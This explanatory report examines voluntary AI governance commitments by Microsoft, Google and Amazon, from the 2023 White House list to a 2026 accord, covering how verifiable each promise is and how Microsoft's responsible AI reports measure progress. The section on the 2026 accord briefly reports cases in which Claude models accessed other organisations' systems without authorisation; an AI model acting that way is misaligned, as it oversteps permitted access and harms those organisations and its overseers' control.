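# AI governance commitments by the large cloud providers: transparency reports, registries of high-risk systems and research computing access

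## What the cloud providers promised

Cloud providers rent out computing, and now also AI models, over the internet. The three largest American providers are Amazon (Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud). Since 2023, all three have publicly promised to test their AI and account for it in specific ways. Most of these commitments are voluntary.

The best-known commitments date from July 2023, when Amazon, Google, Microsoft and four other AI companies agreed to a common list of eight with the White House. Microsoft published a longer list of its own the same week. It promised an annual public report on how it manages AI, support for a national registry of high-risk AI systems, and cooperation with the National Science Foundation on a shared computing resource for academic researchers. Amazon and Google promised nothing on the registry or research computing.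 Google's promise on reporting was looser than Microsoft's, and Amazon offered only documents about individual products.

### Developer, host and supplier

Cloud providers play three roles in AI. They are developers when they train their own models, hosts when they sell customers access to another company's models, and suppliers of computing when they rent out chips that others use for training. One company can play all three roles at once, sometimes for the same partner.

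Ahead of the UK's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that OpenAI was developing its models on Azure's supercomputers, and that Microsoft then sold access to those models through its Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft also hosted Meta's Llama 2, with a content filter switched on by default, and said it might train highly capable models of its own later. Amazon, by contrast, sells its own Nova models through Bedrock, the AWS service for AI models, and called itself "both a developer and deployer of AI" in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

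The worth of a provider's promise depends on whether it developed the model or just hosts it. In its July 2023 list, Microsoft (2023) promised that before it released any highly capable model it had trained itself, independent outside experts would red-team it, which means attacking the system on purpose to find its faults. For OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft promised to refer customers to whatever red-team results OpenAI made available.

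### Frontier models and high-risk systems

Nearly all of these promises use the term "frontier model", which means a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. That level changes with every release, and nobody has found a satisfactory way to set the cutoff. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues that counting the arithmetic operations used in training catches some harmless models and misses some risky ones. Google would accept the threshold of 10^26 operations, which some regulations already use, as a temporary measure. It then wants a test of what a model can do, such as whether it can meaningfully help with a cyberattack or give expert-level help in making chemical or biological weapons.

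A high-risk AI system is one whose use can seriously affect people's safety or rights, for example in hiring, credit, policing or health care. This has little to do with how capable the system is. A simple program that ranks job applicants may be high-risk, while a frontier model used to draft party invitations is not. Laws differ on which uses are high-risk. Microsoft used the term in three of its July 2023 commitments without defining it, so the company can partly decide what those commitments cover.

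### The eight White House commitments

The official text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Under it, the companies agreed to:

1. red-team their models, using both their own staff and outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, self-replication, and bias;
2. share information with each other and with governments about risks and about attempts to get around safeguards;
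3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop watermarks or similar marks so that users can recognise AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its abilities, limits, suitable uses and safety tests;
7. give priority to research on societal risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy;
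8. build frontier systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

These commitments do not oblige a company to report on itself every year, to back a registry or to give academics access to computing. The White House called the documents in the sixth commitment "transparency reports", and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) repeats the term. This can be confusing, because each report covers a single model. A company could publish one with every release and keep the commitment in full without ever giving an account of its AI programme as a whole. Individual companies could also add commitments of their own.

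The first seven signatories, in July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), eight more followed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen.

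The scope of the commitments changed between the first and second waves. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they excluded every product already on sale. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as the benchmarks. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model. This makes little difference to a company at the frontier but a large one to a company behind it. For example, a new model that beat Amazon's Titan but fell short of GPT-4 would, if Amazon made it, be covered by the September wording but not the July wording. The September text does not mention the July one, so it is unclear whether the first seven companies ever took on the wider scope.

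But other September changes narrowed the commitments. Red-teaming and information-sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts, and companies had to attend to the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The White House also added a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. That distinction is sensible, especially for cloud providers, but the text never assigns any commitment to any role, so a host still cannot tell which of the eight apply to a model that it sells but did not make.

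No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept these commitments. On the day of the announcement, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) called it a design flaw that the companies had made public promises without anyone creating a way to monitor what they did or inform the public about it.

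The commitments have outlasted the policy that grew from them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) describes the order as building on the companies' promises. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 orders and memoranda, including Order 14110 but not the company commitments. The commitments were never an act of government, so a president could not revoke them, and Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid them. Under the text, the companies intend to keep them until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" take effect, but it doesn't define how similar a regulation must be.

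### Microsoft's fourteen

Microsoft's own list, dated 19 July 2023, is thirteen pages long and overlaps heavily with the White House's. The company sorted its fourteen commitments into three groups.

Commitments 1 to 5 concern building safe systems. Besides red-teaming and marks on AI-generated images, Microsoft promised to work with Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic and OpenAI on standards for safety testing, and to update the White House at the end of 2023. It promised a written safety plan before training any highly capable model, and "safety brakes" for AI that controls critical infrastructure. It also promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to attest to this in its customer contracts. That last promise is unusual because customers can rely more firmly on a statement in a contract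 than on one on a company's website.

Commitments 6 to 9 concern security. They are to protect AI products against attack, exchange information on threats, and support a licensing regime for highly capable models and "know-your-customer" checks on their users.

The last group of commitments, 10 to 14, is about trust. Number 10 covers product documentation and telling people when they are dealing with an AI. The other four went furthest beyond what the White House had asked for.

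In commitment 11, Microsoft promised to "increase investment in its academic research programs" so that outside researchers could use its foundation models and the Azure OpenAI Service "to undertake research and validate findings". Researchers would get access through an API, which lets them query a model on Microsoft's servers without receiving the model itself. Microsoft said it would design the programme to suit a diverse range of institutions, including American universities that mainly serve minority students. It did not specify an amount or a baseline, so any increase would satisfy the wording.

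Number 12 concerns the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme led by the National Science Foundation that gives researchers computing, data and models. In 2023 it was still a plan. Microsoft promised to work with the foundation "to explore Microsoft's participation in a pilot project". Read literally, this required only discussions about taking part. In its public announcement, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, the company went further and described the same item as "supporting a pilot". It also said it would welcome opening the resource to universities in allied countries, naming the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan.

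In commitment 13, Microsoft promised an annual report to inform the public about its "policies, systems, progress, and performance in managing ...". This is the firmest of the four commitments, because Microsoft needed nobody's help to publish a report and anyone can see whether one has appeared in a given year. The commitment is less firm about the report's content. In the detailed version, Microsoft said the report would explain how its governance systems work and develop, and would include case studies. Elsewhere in the list it added cybersecurity information "as appropriate". The headline mentions "performance", but Microsoft set out no measure of it and promised no outside check of the report.

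In commitment 14, Microsoft said it would "support the development of a national registry of high-risk AI systems", open to inspection, so that people could learn "where and how those systems are in use". It envisioned a website run by the federal government, with entries written for readers without technical training. Each entry would describe a system as deployed, its context of use, and the steps taken to keep it safe and respectful of rights. The model was Amsterdam's Algorithm Register, in which the city explains how it uses AI. Microsoft offered to help write the template for entries and to pass the finished template on to customers who deploy high-risk systems. It did not promise to enter its own systems, or to publish a list of them if the federal government never built the registry. Creating the registry was up to the government, so Microsoft could keep this commitment even if no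 system was ever listed.

### What Google and Amazon promised on the same matters

Google and Amazon both published statements when they joined the White House commitments. Google's was titled *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, and Amazon's repeated the eight commitments in its own list. Both cover much less than Microsoft's statement.

| | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
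|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the company's AI programme | Every year | "Regular", with no interval given | No promise |
| National registry of high-risk systems | Support for a federal registry | No promise | No promise |
| Computing and models for academics | Exploring a part in the NAIRR pilot; more investment in model access | No promise | No promise |

Google's single entry rests on one phrase, its promise to keep building trust by "sharing regular progress reports on our work". *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, which Google published later in 2023, goes through the eight commitments one at a time but does not commit the company to a registry or to taking part in NAIRR. The closest it comes to research support is the Digital Futures Project, which gives grants to think tanks and universities for work on AI and society. These grants are useful, but they do not give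 researchers access to a model's internals.

The lack of a promise is weak evidence about what a company does, though. Google never promised to report annually, but it was still publishing in February 2026, when its *Progress Report* (2026) came out. Under Google's looser wording, the public has no date after which it could call the next report late. Google's position on registries seems settled. It argued in its June 2026 policy paper that, for AI below the frontier, the federal government needs no new regimes that duplicate existing law. The paper's summary of proposals covers jobs, children, copyright, energy, privacy and watermarks, but not a registry.

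Amazon has responded to questions about transparency with AI Service Cards, each of which sets out the intended uses and limits of one AWS service. Microsoft publishes similar documents, called Transparency Notes, and in 2023 it also promised an annual report, while Amazon did not go beyond documents about individual products. Looking back on the commitments a year later, Amazon wrote that it was fair to ask companies to be transparent about how they develop and deploy AI, and cited more than 10 Service Cards as its contribution. It also counted more than 70 responsible-AI features, over 500 papers and blog posts, and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. These figures measure activity, not whether Amazon had ever held back a product or turned away a customer on safety grounds.

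A shareholder proposal published by IPJC (2026), a faith-based group that campaigns through shareholdings, asks Amazon to report whether its sales of AI and cloud services match its own responsible-AI principles, and to list and explain the cases where they do not.

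## How to write a commitment that can be checked

Outsiders can check a commitment if two of them, working separately from the same evidence, would agree on whether the company kept it. A commitment like this specifies seven things: who acts, what they will do (the verb), to what (the object), which products or models it covers (the scope), the date, the evidence that will show they have done it, and what follows if they haven't. The examples below split three of Microsoft's July 2023 commitments into these parts.

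| Part | Annual report | Registry | Research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Microsoft | Microsoft, though only the government can build the registry | Microsoft and the National Science Foundation |
| Verb | "will release" | "will support" | "will collaborate" to "explore" |
| Object | A transparency report | The development of a national registry | Taking part in a NAIRR pilot |
| Scope | Microsoft's management of AI | High-risk systems, with no definition | One pilot project |
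| Date | Every year, with no date for the first | None | None |
| Evidence | The report itself | None named | None named |
| If Microsoft fails | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

The bottom row would look the same for Microsoft's other eleven commitments.

### What the verb lets an outsider test

The verb in a commitment matters most, because it determines what an outsider should look for. If a company promises to release a report, outsiders can easily find out whether it did. "Publish", "deploy" and "attest" are similarly easy to check, because they describe something the company can finish on its own, usually with a visible result.

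A promise to "support" a policy is hard to test. Microsoft promised to support the registry, a licensing regime for highly capable models, and know-your-customer checks, all of which depend largely on governments. A single letter to a senator would count as support, while lobbying against a registry bill would break the promise. An outsider can therefore catch a company that opposes what it promised to support, but can't distinguish one that worked hard from one that did almost nothing. Describing the policy in detail makes the promise somewhat easier to check. On licensing, Microsoft described the rules it wanted, including advance notice of large training runs and licences for companies that run AI data centres. Anyone can compare a later bill, and Microsoft's lobbying on it, with that description.

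"Explore" is even weaker, because talks alone can satisfy it. Microsoft wrote in the same document that it was already "in discussions" with part of the National Science Foundation about how it could contribute to a pilot, so it had met most of this commitment when it published the document.

Two other commitments, on testing and on telling people when they are dealing with an AI, begin with "will continue to". They can be worth having, because a company under pressure might otherwise drop the practice, but keeping them requires no change from what the company already does.

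Even a commitment with a strong verb can't be checked if nobody outside the company can see the result. Microsoft promised a safety plan for each highly capable model by a definite deadline, the start of training, but it didn't promise to publish the plan, so outsiders can't tell whether one exists. It also said it would share summaries of its red-team tests on high-risk systems with "key stakeholders as appropriate", which lets the company choose who sees them and when. The testers had to be independent of the product team, but they could be Microsoft employees.

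Microsoft's promise about AI-generated images was the easiest in the list to check. The company said it would automatically attach signed information about origin to images from two named products, Designer and Bing Image Creator, using a published technical specification. It expected to finish the engineering by the end of 2023 but did not commit to that date. Anyone could have made an image in January 2024 and looked for the signed information.

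Microsoft promised to help develop safety-testing standards that would be "clear, definite, and capable of being evaluated independently by third parties", but it did not hold its own commitments to those criteria.

### What the 2023 scope clauses leave out

The scope clause in the White House commitments determines how many models they cover. In July 2023 the threshold was the industry frontier, and in September it was the signing company's own best model. Neither text gives a way to measure how powerful a model is. It is also unclear whether the threshold stays at its 2023 level or rises with each new release, which greatly affects how many models are covered. The table shows how the clause applies to five kinds of new model, with GPT-4 representing the best model on the market in 2023.

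| New model | July, fixed threshold | July, rising threshold | September, fixed threshold | September, rising threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The most powerful model on the market | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its maker's best, better than GPT-4 but behind a rival's latest | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Its maker's best, but weaker than GPT-4 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
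| A cheaper model, better than GPT-4 but weaker than its maker's flagship | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A specialised model, dangerous in one field but weak overall | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

If the July threshold rises, a company that is always in second place never has to test its models, however dangerous they become. If the threshold is fixed, it now covers nearly every general-purpose model that a large developer releases, including cheap ones that nobody would call frontier models. The September clause covers companies that are behind, but if its threshold rises, a company could release a series of models just below its flagship without having to report on or red-team any of them.

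No reading of the commitment covers specialised models. A model tuned for biology might give real help to someone making a weapon while being worse than GPT-4 at almost everything else.

A drafter can close most of these gaps by setting the date, naming a test and adding a second trigger for dangerous abilities. For example, a clause could cover "every model we release after 1 January 2027 that scores above a stated level on a named test, or that gives a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon". Someone would still have to decide what "meaningful" means, but the argument would be about a particular model's test results.

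### The registry commitment, rewritten

Suppose Microsoft wanted to make its registry commitment again on 1 January 2027, in a form that a third party could judge a year later. Microsoft can't build a federal registry, so the new text has to separate information about its own systems, which it controls, from the registry, which it can only argue for. Microsoft should have much of the information already, because it promised in 2023 to maintain an internal inventory of its AI systems.

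The text also has to define "high-risk". It could borrow a definition from a law, but legislatures amend their laws, so it is simpler to list the uses. It also has to define whose systems count. Microsoft's customers build hiring and lending tools on Azure, and Microsoft may know little about them. It seems fair to hold Microsoft fully responsible for products it designs or markets for these uses, such as the recruiting tools of its subsidiary LinkedIn, and for systems it uses on its own staff and applicants. It can reasonably promise less about the tools its customers build.

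The new commitment might read:

1. By 31 March 2027, Microsoft will send the Department of Commerce a draft template for a national registry, and publish it the same day. During 2027 it will publish every position it takes on registry legislation within 30 days of taking it.
2. By 30 September 2027, Microsoft will publish a free web page with an entry for every AI system that it designs, markets or itself uses in the United States to help decide who gets a job, a loan or medical treatment, or whom the police investigate.
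3. Each entry will state in plain language what the system does, who uses it and where, what data it draws on, how Microsoft tested it for errors and bias, what the tests found, and how a person can challenge a decision.
4. Microsoft may withhold an entry for security reasons, but it will publish the number withheld and a reason for each.
5. By the same date, Microsoft will send the template to every customer that it knows to be using its services for these purposes, and publish how many received it.
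6. If a federal registry opens, Microsoft will submit its entries within 90 days.
7. By 31 December 2027, an outside reviewer with access to Microsoft's internal inventory will publish a verdict on each clause. If Microsoft has missed one, it will say so at the top of the web page within 30 days and give a new date.

Most of the reviewer's work is then simply to check whether the template went out by 31 March and whether each entry has all its fields. If no federal registry has opened, the reviewer should mark clause 6 as "not triggered" rather than "kept", so that Microsoft doesn't get credit for something that never happened.

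It is hard to check that a registry of high-risk systems is complete. A short list might mean that Microsoft has few such systems or that it left most of them out, so the reviewer has to sample the company's inventory. It is better to sample from all the systems in the inventory with any use in employment, lending, health care or policing. Sampling only the systems Microsoft has labelled high-risk would miss any that were mislabelled, and sampling the whole inventory would mostly turn up low-risk tools such as spelling checkers.

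If the reviewer draws 60 systems at random from that pool and finds that none were wrongly left off the web page, the reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the pool were. If 5% were, a sample of 60 would include none of them about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). This assumes that the inventory is complete, so the reviewer should also look for products that Microsoft advertises for these uses and check that the inventory includes them.

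The rewrite is narrower than Microsoft's original commitment, which was about a registry for the whole country. Most of the new clauses require only a list from Microsoft. The rewrite also replaces one sentence with seven clauses, and Microsoft's lawyers would probably object to several of them.

### The case for looser wording

Companies have some good reasons to prefer a one-sentence commitment. AI changes quickly, and a promise that names a technique may be out of date within a year. Microsoft was sensible to write that its "safety brakes" for critical infrastructure would differ from system to system. Rapid change justifies leaving the method open, but it is little reason to omit a deadline or the evidence that would show the commitment was met. A company can also reserve the right to amend a commitment, as long as it publishes the change and the reason before the deadline.

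Security is a better reason for keeping some things private. A full account of how testers broke a model would help others break it. Microsoft said it would not publish vulnerability information that might put customers, suppliers, partners or competitors "in imminent danger", which seems reasonable. But a company can keep the details of a flaw secret and still state that a test took place, who ran it and how many findings it withheld. An outside reviewer bound by confidentiality can read the withheld details.

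A precise promise also carries more legal risk. It is easier to break than a vague one, and easier to sue over, so a lawyer who cared only about liability would always choose "support" over "release". If outsiders insist on precision, companies may promise less. In most cases that seems acceptable, because the public loses little when a company withdraws a promise it could hardly have broken. The exception is when an idea is at an early stage. In July 2023 there was no NAIRR pilot to join, and "explore" was an honest description of what Microsoft could offer. Even so, the company could have promised to announce by a certain date whether it would take part, and with what resources.

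### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of voluntary commitments at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the document the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It has one page of text and one of signatures. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

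Four chief executives signed: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. So did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to take four steps:

1. set up internal controls that track what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that stop models from breaking into other systems;
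2. give an internal team the job of checking that the controls work and that staff fix any problems;
3. bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check the same things;
4. put an independent committee of the board in charge of overseeing all this and receiving the reports.

Mascellino links the wording about models breaking into systems to recent disclosures by three of the signatories, including four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation.

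Of the three large cloud providers, only Google signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, both attended the lunch where the executives agreed it, according to *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* (Stan, 2026). Neither company appears to have explained why it stayed out. Seeing themselves mainly as hosts of other companies' models may not be the reason, since Google also runs a large cloud business and Nvidia, which is best known for selling chips, signed too. Microsoft and Amazon may still accept the four steps, but the accord gives nobody a basis for asking whether they have taken them.

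In some respects the accord is better drafted than the 2023 commitments. It assigns each job to a team, an auditor or a committee, and an outsider could at least ask whether these exist. Its verbs, such as "implement" and "partner", also describe things that a company can do alone. Press coverage may confuse readers about how strong the commitments are, since webindia123 writes that the accord "mandates" the steps and Mascellino writes that companies "should" take them. The signatories themselves say they are "committed to doing this".

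The other parts are weaker. The accord requires "robust" controls but sets no standard for robustness, and each company can decide what to monitor and how closely. This is the main criticism in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026). The auditors report to the board, and press accounts mention no duty to publish their findings. As signed, the accord had no dates or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it.

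It is also unclear how much companies would need to change to meet the accord. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised them before. This may have something to do with who wrote the accord. Stan, drawing on reporting by Semafor and Politico, writes that Zuckerberg came up with it and circulated the draft, while Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

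The dates came later, when the White House published five deadlines after the six companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | An announcement naming the team or its head |
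| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | The plan itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Nothing, unless the company reports the meeting |

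These dates are an improvement, because by early February 2027 anyone will be able to ask each company for five specific things, but the verbs in the commitments still matter. Stan (2026) notes in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that there is no date for completing the audits, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and keep that commitment even if the auditor never finished any work. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January. A company that tried and failed would have kept its word. There are still no penalties for breaking any of these commitments.

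Some critics doubt that better drafting would be enough. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued after the signing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

### When a public promise gains legal force

A company's voluntary commitment doesn't usually create a legal duty to the public by itself, but it can become legally binding, most often through consumer protection law or a contract.

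In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC has long applied this to companies that break their own privacy promises. In 2011 it charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled without a fine, under an order not to mislead users again. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the order. Often the first case produces an order, and the large penalties come if the company violates it.

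Under this test, some of Microsoft's 2023 commitments would be much easier to enforce than others. If Microsoft told customers that outside experts had red-teamed a model when nobody had, the statement would be false and might well affect whether they bought access. A case over the registry commitment would be much harder to bring, because "will support" is difficult to prove false and few people choose a cloud provider for its position on a federal registry. The features that let an outsider check a promise are largely the ones that let a regulator enforce it, so the companies' worry about legal exposure is reasonable.

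CBS News reported in October 2026, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC can issue a subpoena without having found that anyone broke the law. The White House has not presented the FTC as the accord's enforcer. Duball noticed that Trump left it out when he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. States can also act, and California's SB 53 makes some false statements about AI safety unlawful in their own right.

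Microsoft promised to attest in contracts to its "alignment" with the AI Risk Management Framework. If it does and the statement is false, the customer may be able to sue for breach without persuading a regulator to act. Members of the public can't sue, and cloud contracts commonly limit how much a customer can recover. "Alignment" is also a loose term, and the framework sets no threshold for compliance.

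Microsoft proposed that federal agencies buy AI for critical decisions only from suppliers that had attested to meeting a minimum standard, and that the government draft standard contract terms. A new office at the National Institute of Standards and Technology could set the minimum standard. A supplier that knowingly lied to win such a contract could face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Large private customers can already ask a provider to copy its public promise into their contract, with a date, a form of evidence and a right to leave if the provider fails to deliver.

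## How to write and read a company's annual responsible AI report

An annual responsible AI report is a company's public account of how it reviewed, tested and released its AI over a year, and of what went wrong. Microsoft promised one in July 2023 and has published three, in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026. Shared templates exist, including one from the OECD, but Microsoft alone decides what goes into its report. The company has to set the reporting period, choose what to measure, collect the figures, describe its failures, have someone check the draft, and publish it. A weak choice at any of these steps usually shows in the published report.

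### Fixing the period

A company can report on the calendar year or on its financial year, which at Microsoft runs from July to June. Either works if every figure covers the same twelve months and each report starts where the previous one ended.

The periods covered by Microsoft's annual reports vary both within and between reports. In the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the figures on staff and training run to the end of 2023, while the account of new tools continues into March 2024. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) counts product reviews and red-team tests for calendar 2024. The *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts reviews from July 2025 to June 2026, but red-team tests and incidents for calendar 2025, so no review count covers January to June 2025.

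Microsoft may have had a harmless reason for the switch, such as a move to the financial year, but it didn't give one. One sentence with the total for the missing six months would have supplied the missing data. Readers should also check which period phrases like "over the last year" cover, because they recur throughout the 2026 report and can refer to different twelve-month periods on different pages.

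The dates also leave it unclear what "annual" means. The first report came out ten months after the promise, the second 13 months after the first, and the third 15 months after the second. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the blog post that launched the latest one, calls it the "third annual" report. That is fair if "annual" means once per calendar year, but if it means every twelve months, Microsoft has been late twice. The original promise set no date, so it allows either reading. If the next interval grew by another two months, the fourth report would come out in February 2028, and 2027 would have none. A promise to publish by 30 September each year, covering the twelve months to 30 June, would remove the ambiguity.

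### Process measures and outcome measures

Process measures count activity, such as reviews held or staff trained, while outcome measures count results, such as releases stopped, harmful outputs that got past a filter, or people harmed. Companies prefer process measures because they are easy to collect and largely under the company's control. These measures show that a programme exists and roughly how big it is, but a review team that approved everything would report the same number of reviews as a strict one.

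Most of the figures in Microsoft's reports are process measures, and some are poor ones. In all three reports, 99% of employees had completed the company's course on business conduct, which covers responsible AI. That figure has almost no room to improve, and finishing a compulsory course is weak evidence that employees learned anything.

The choice of process measure can also affect whether an activity appears to have grown or shrunk. Microsoft held seven sessions on responsible AI in an internal learning series in 2024, with 6,798 attendees, and more than 45 such sessions in the first part of 2026, with more than 4,000 attendees. The number of sessions grew more than sixfold, while attendance fell by about 40%. The later figures cover less than a full year and may describe a different programme, so they don't reliably show whether the training grew or shrank.

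The best outcome measures in Microsoft's 2025 report are in its case studies, one of which covers Phi, a family of small language models. Testers found that one Phi-4 model guessed sensitive attributes, such as country of origin, from a speaker's voice in 27% of test prompts. When the developers added an instruction not to do this, the rate fell to 0.4%. With both rates, a reader can see how big the problem was and how well the fix worked. Microsoft also wrote that harmful content from the earlier Phi-3 models fell by 75% on average. That figure is less useful without the starting rate, because a 75% cut could take the rate from 40% to 10% or from 0.4% to 0.1%.

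Microsoft's 2026 case studies mostly describe safety results with adjectives instead of rates. Microsoft wrote that its image generator MAI-Image-1 produced a "limited set" of harmful outputs before the team added filters. It also wrote that Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks, showed "a higher degree of resistance" to attacks, but gave no baseline. In the same report, Microsoft did give figures for productivity, stating that developers finished certain coding tasks 55% faster with GitHub Copilot and that the human resources department handled 20% more cases. Microsoft's separate documents on individual models may contain some of the missing safety rates, but a reader would expect to find the main ones in the annual report.

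Outcome measures can mislead too. A fall in reported incidents might mean that products became safer or that the company stopped looking for incidents. It helps to publish each outcome with a measure of how thoroughly the company checked, for example the number of incidents with the share of products it monitors. The company should also choose its measures before the year begins, when it doesn't yet know which ones will make it look good.

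### Collecting figures that readers can compare

Before collecting data, the company needs a written definition of each unit it will count. For example, it needs to decide whether a product that returns for a second review counts once or twice. Applying the definition consistently matters more than which one the company chooses. When a definition has to change, the company can publish one year's figures under both versions so that readers can connect the old series to the new one.

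The first table shows four measures that appeared in Microsoft's first report and what became of them.

| Measure | May 2024 report | June 2025 report | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the "responsible AI community" | More than 400 | No total | No total |
| Responsible AI tools for customers | 30, with more than 100 features | 30, with more than 155 features | No total |
| Transparency Notes published since 2019 | 33 | 40 | No total, but 20 cards of a new kind since January 2026 |
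| Employees who completed the conduct course | 99% | 99% | 99% |

Only the least informative measure appeared in all three reports. Losing the tool count matters little, since "feature" can be defined so loosely. The staff figure was more useful. In 2024 Microsoft reported that its responsible AI community had grown from 350 to more than 400 people in six months. Without a current total, outsiders can't tell whether staffing has kept up with the number of products to review.

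The second table covers reviews, tests and incidents. Microsoft puts generative AI products and features through a general review before release. It also requires a "sensitive use" review for any AI system, generative or not, that could significantly affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights.

| Measure | Figure for 2024 | Latest figure | Can a reader compare them? |
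|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-use reviews | No total, but 77% involved generative AI | More than 450, July 2025 to June 2026 | No |
| Generative AI reviews | More than 1,300 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 | Roughly |
| Red-team operations | 67 | More than 100, in 2025 | Yes, if "operation" has kept its meaning |
| Incidents | No total | More than 600 safety or security cases, in 2025 | No |

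Generative AI reviews rose by about 90%, but the midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart, so the annual growth rate is roughly 55%. A reader who assumed from the reports' dates that the figures were one year apart would overstate the growth.

The red-team figures are the easiest to compare in the reports because both cover calendar years. The number of operations rose by only about half while generative AI reviews nearly doubled, so the ratio fell from about one operation for every 19 reviews in 2024 to about one for every 25 in the latest figures. This drop isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the review and red-team periods don't match exactly, product teams also do some red-teaming, and a central team should concentrate on the riskiest products.

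In its 2025 report, Microsoft wrote that its AI Red Team had tested every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every Phi model released. A measure of coverage like this is more useful than a count of tests, because a company can run more tests each year while testing a smaller share of what it releases. The 2026 report has no equivalent statement, which makes Microsoft's testing harder to judge.

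### What 450 and 2,500 reviews tell a reader

The two headline figures in the 2026 report are twelve-month totals of more than 450 sensitive-use reviews (about nine a week) and nearly 2,500 generative AI reviews (about 48 a week). The two totals shouldn't be added together, because a product such as Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, can need both kinds of review.

Microsoft has handled more than 1,900 sensitive-use submissions since 2019, which implies that about 1,450 came before July 2025, or around 230 a year. The latest year had about twice that average. More than 30% of the latest cases, or at least 135, involved agents or other autonomous features. Nearly 30% were systems Microsoft built for particular customers, and about a fifth of those, fewer than 30 cases, were in health care and life sciences.

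It is less clear what Microsoft was counting. In different places it described the 2,500 as product and feature reviews, as releases it had assessed, and as cases that teams had submitted for guidance. These could be quite different numbers, because a team might submit a case and then abandon the product, or put one product through several reviews.

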